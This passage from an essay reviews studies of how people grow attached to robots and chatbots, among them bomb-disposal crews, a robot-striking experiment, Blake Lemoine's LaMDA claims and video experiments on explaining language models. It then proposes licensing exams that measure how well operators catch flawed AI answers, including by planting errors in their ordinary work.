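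The crews still formed attachments to their robots. Some named them, sometimes after wives or girlfriends, and painted the names on the machines. They described feeling angry and sad when a robot was destroyed. An interviewee might say the loss mattered because the robot was an important tool, then add "poor little guy". Some mentioned holding a funeral for a robot.

These interviews show that trained people who understand a machine and depend on it can still grow fond of it, even when its maker gave it hardly any humanlike features. A ban on such features would have changed little here. The crews had been trained to operate robots and dispose of bombs, but not to resist attachment, so the interviews provide no evidence on whether training people to resist it works.

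The personnel told Carpenter that their feelings did not affect how they did the job. If they were right, Dennett's operators could "befriend" their tools, as he expected them to, and still work safely. But people are poor judges of whether they hesitated, and few soldiers would want to admit that they had put a colleague at risk to spare a robot. Researchers could test the claim by comparing how quickly crews send named and unnamed robots towards a simulated bomb.

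### Striking a robot with a name and a story

In an experiment published in 2015, Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal measured people's hesitation when asked to hit a small, insect-like toy robot with a mallet. Some participants first heard a short story that gave the robot a name and a personality. The researchers also varied whether the robot moved in a lifelike way, and gave participants a questionnaire about empathy.

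People who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel for others in trouble, hesitated longer before striking the robot. The link was stronger when the robot had a backstory. A few sentences of background can therefore affect how some people treat a machine they know is a toy, and companion apps supply much more background than that.

The participants were not professionals, and pausing before using a mallet is very different from accepting a wrong diagnosis. Some may have hesitated because they disliked breaking things. The experiment also didn't test whether training shortens the pause.

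If hesitation depends largely on a person's character, a licensing exam that penalised it might mostly select people with little empathic concern. A hospital would not want to choose its nurses that way. It would do better to accept the hesitation and check that the nurse then reaches the right decision.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine was a software engineer at Google whose work included testing LaMDA, the company's chatbot, for discriminatory language. In 2022 he told the *Washington Post* that LaMDA was conscious, had feelings and was in an important sense a person. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him for violating its confidentiality policies. Seth points out in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that firing someone for breaching confidentiality does not show that he was wrong.

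Lemoine knew far more about software than the average user, and he had examined this system for faults. His case shows that technical knowledge does not protect everyone from seeing a mind in a chatbot, but it cannot show how often this happens. Many other people at Google worked on LaMDA without announcing that it was conscious, and newspapers had no reason to write about them. Lemoine, who was also a priest, said he based his conclusion on his religious beliefs, so his technical training may have had little to do with it.

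Nothing in the case shows that he followed bad advice from LaMDA. He might have passed Dennett's exam easily, since his job was to find what was wrong with its output. To fail him, a state would have to ask candidates whether the system was conscious and decide which answer was correct. Experts disagree on that question, so the state would be certifying an opinion. Seth, a neuroscientist, argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, but he notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks conscious machines already exist.

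### Explaining how language models work

A milder version of Dennett's training would explain the mechanism and let people draw their own conclusions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three videos of up to five minutes, based partly on Dennett's account of how people explain behaviour. One explained how language models produce text and presented them as machines. Another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as potential companions with intentions. In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one video or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired.

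The machine video did not reliably lower these ratings compared with no video. The companion video raised them to an average of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups. Its viewers attributed more emotional and cognitive capacities to the models. So a short message can more easily strengthen people's belief that a language model has a mind than weaken it.

One reason may be that the participants already doubted that language models feel anything. The average rating for emotional capacities across all groups was 1.75, close to the bottom of the scale, so a video could hardly lower it much further. Users who have spent a year with an AI companion might start from a higher rating. The explanation might then have more effect, or they might reject it.

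In this experiment, learning how language models work did little to change people's beliefs about the models' minds. People who watched the machine video also felt more positive about the models than people who watched nothing, and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted. Dennett had hoped that training would instead make operators unsympathetic.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants, who also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities. None of the videos changed how often people agreed with Theta overall, and every group agreed with it about three-quarters of the time.

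The machine video made people warier of answers that contradicted themselves. Its viewers agreed with 57% of these, compared with 62% for participants as a whole, and they accepted consistent answers about as readily as everyone else. This looks more like discernment than blanket distrust. But consistency is not a reliable test of whether an answer is right, and half of Theta's contradictory answers still reached the right conclusion. The experiment suggests that one kind of resistance can change without the other, because the video made people slightly more vigilant but didn't change how much mind they saw in the system.

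It is not clear whether such effects last. Chen and colleagues measured them only on the day of testing, and tested different people in 2024 and 2025. UMass' *Poster Session 3* describes a student experiment in which 200 undergraduates learned about AI in either technical or humanlike terms, then answered questions immediately and again two weeks later. Two weeks is still short compared with a career spent using the same system.

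Regular use may instead make AI seem more humanlike. Jinyoung Han and colleagues surveyed 23 people before and after a course in which they used ChatGPT to learn programming and text mining. Afterwards, the learners saw ChatGPT as more humanlike and trusted it more, although they also worried more about privacy. This is weak evidence because the study was small and had no comparison group. But operators would also spend many hours with the system during training, which could make it seem more like a colleague even while their instructors tell them it is a tool.

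### What a licensing exam would have to measure

An exam should count missed errors and false alarms separately, since the students who read Puppart and Aru's text raised more false alarms without catching more errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) shows how to do this for longer pieces of work. It tested ways to make people stop and think before accepting an AI's writing plan and draft. It counted accepting flawed work as "overreliance" and doubting or correcting sound work as "underreliance". People generally judged the flawed work less accurately than the sound work, so an exam with few flawed answers would make them look more competent than they were.

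Operators would also have to retake the exam after months of use, and none of these training studies included such a retest. For example, two operators could pass with the same result as the discerning candidate in Dennett's inverted Turing test, then take a similar exam six months later.

| Exam | Flawed answers caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged | d' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both operators, at the start | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 2.1 |
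| First operator, after six months | 10 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 2.0 |
| Second operator, after six months | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 1.3 |

Both operators now miss half the flawed answers, but for different reasons. The first can still tell good answers from bad almost as well as before, as her d' shows, but she has become less suspicious, perhaps because the system is nearly always right. She needs a reason to be more careful. The second is as suspicious as before but has become worse at finding flaws, perhaps because the provider has updated the system. An examiner who looked only at d' would wrongly conclude that the first operator was fine.

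A scheduled exam would probably miss the first operator's problem, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested. Planting flawed answers in her ordinary work would test her more accurately. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. In a pharmacy, the software would have to stop any planted error before the customer received the drug. The results would also show whether refresher training on real failures keeps working, and how often operators need it.

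The exam should test whether a humanlike manner affects operators' decisions, but it need not ask whether they feel anything for the system. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested different humanlike designs for a financial advice system on 1,256 people and found that they made people trust the system more, and so see less risk in it. An examiner could present the same flawed answers in plain text to some operators and in a warm, first-person voice to others. If operators caught fewer flaws in the warm version, they would need training to resist its influence, or the provider could remove the voice.
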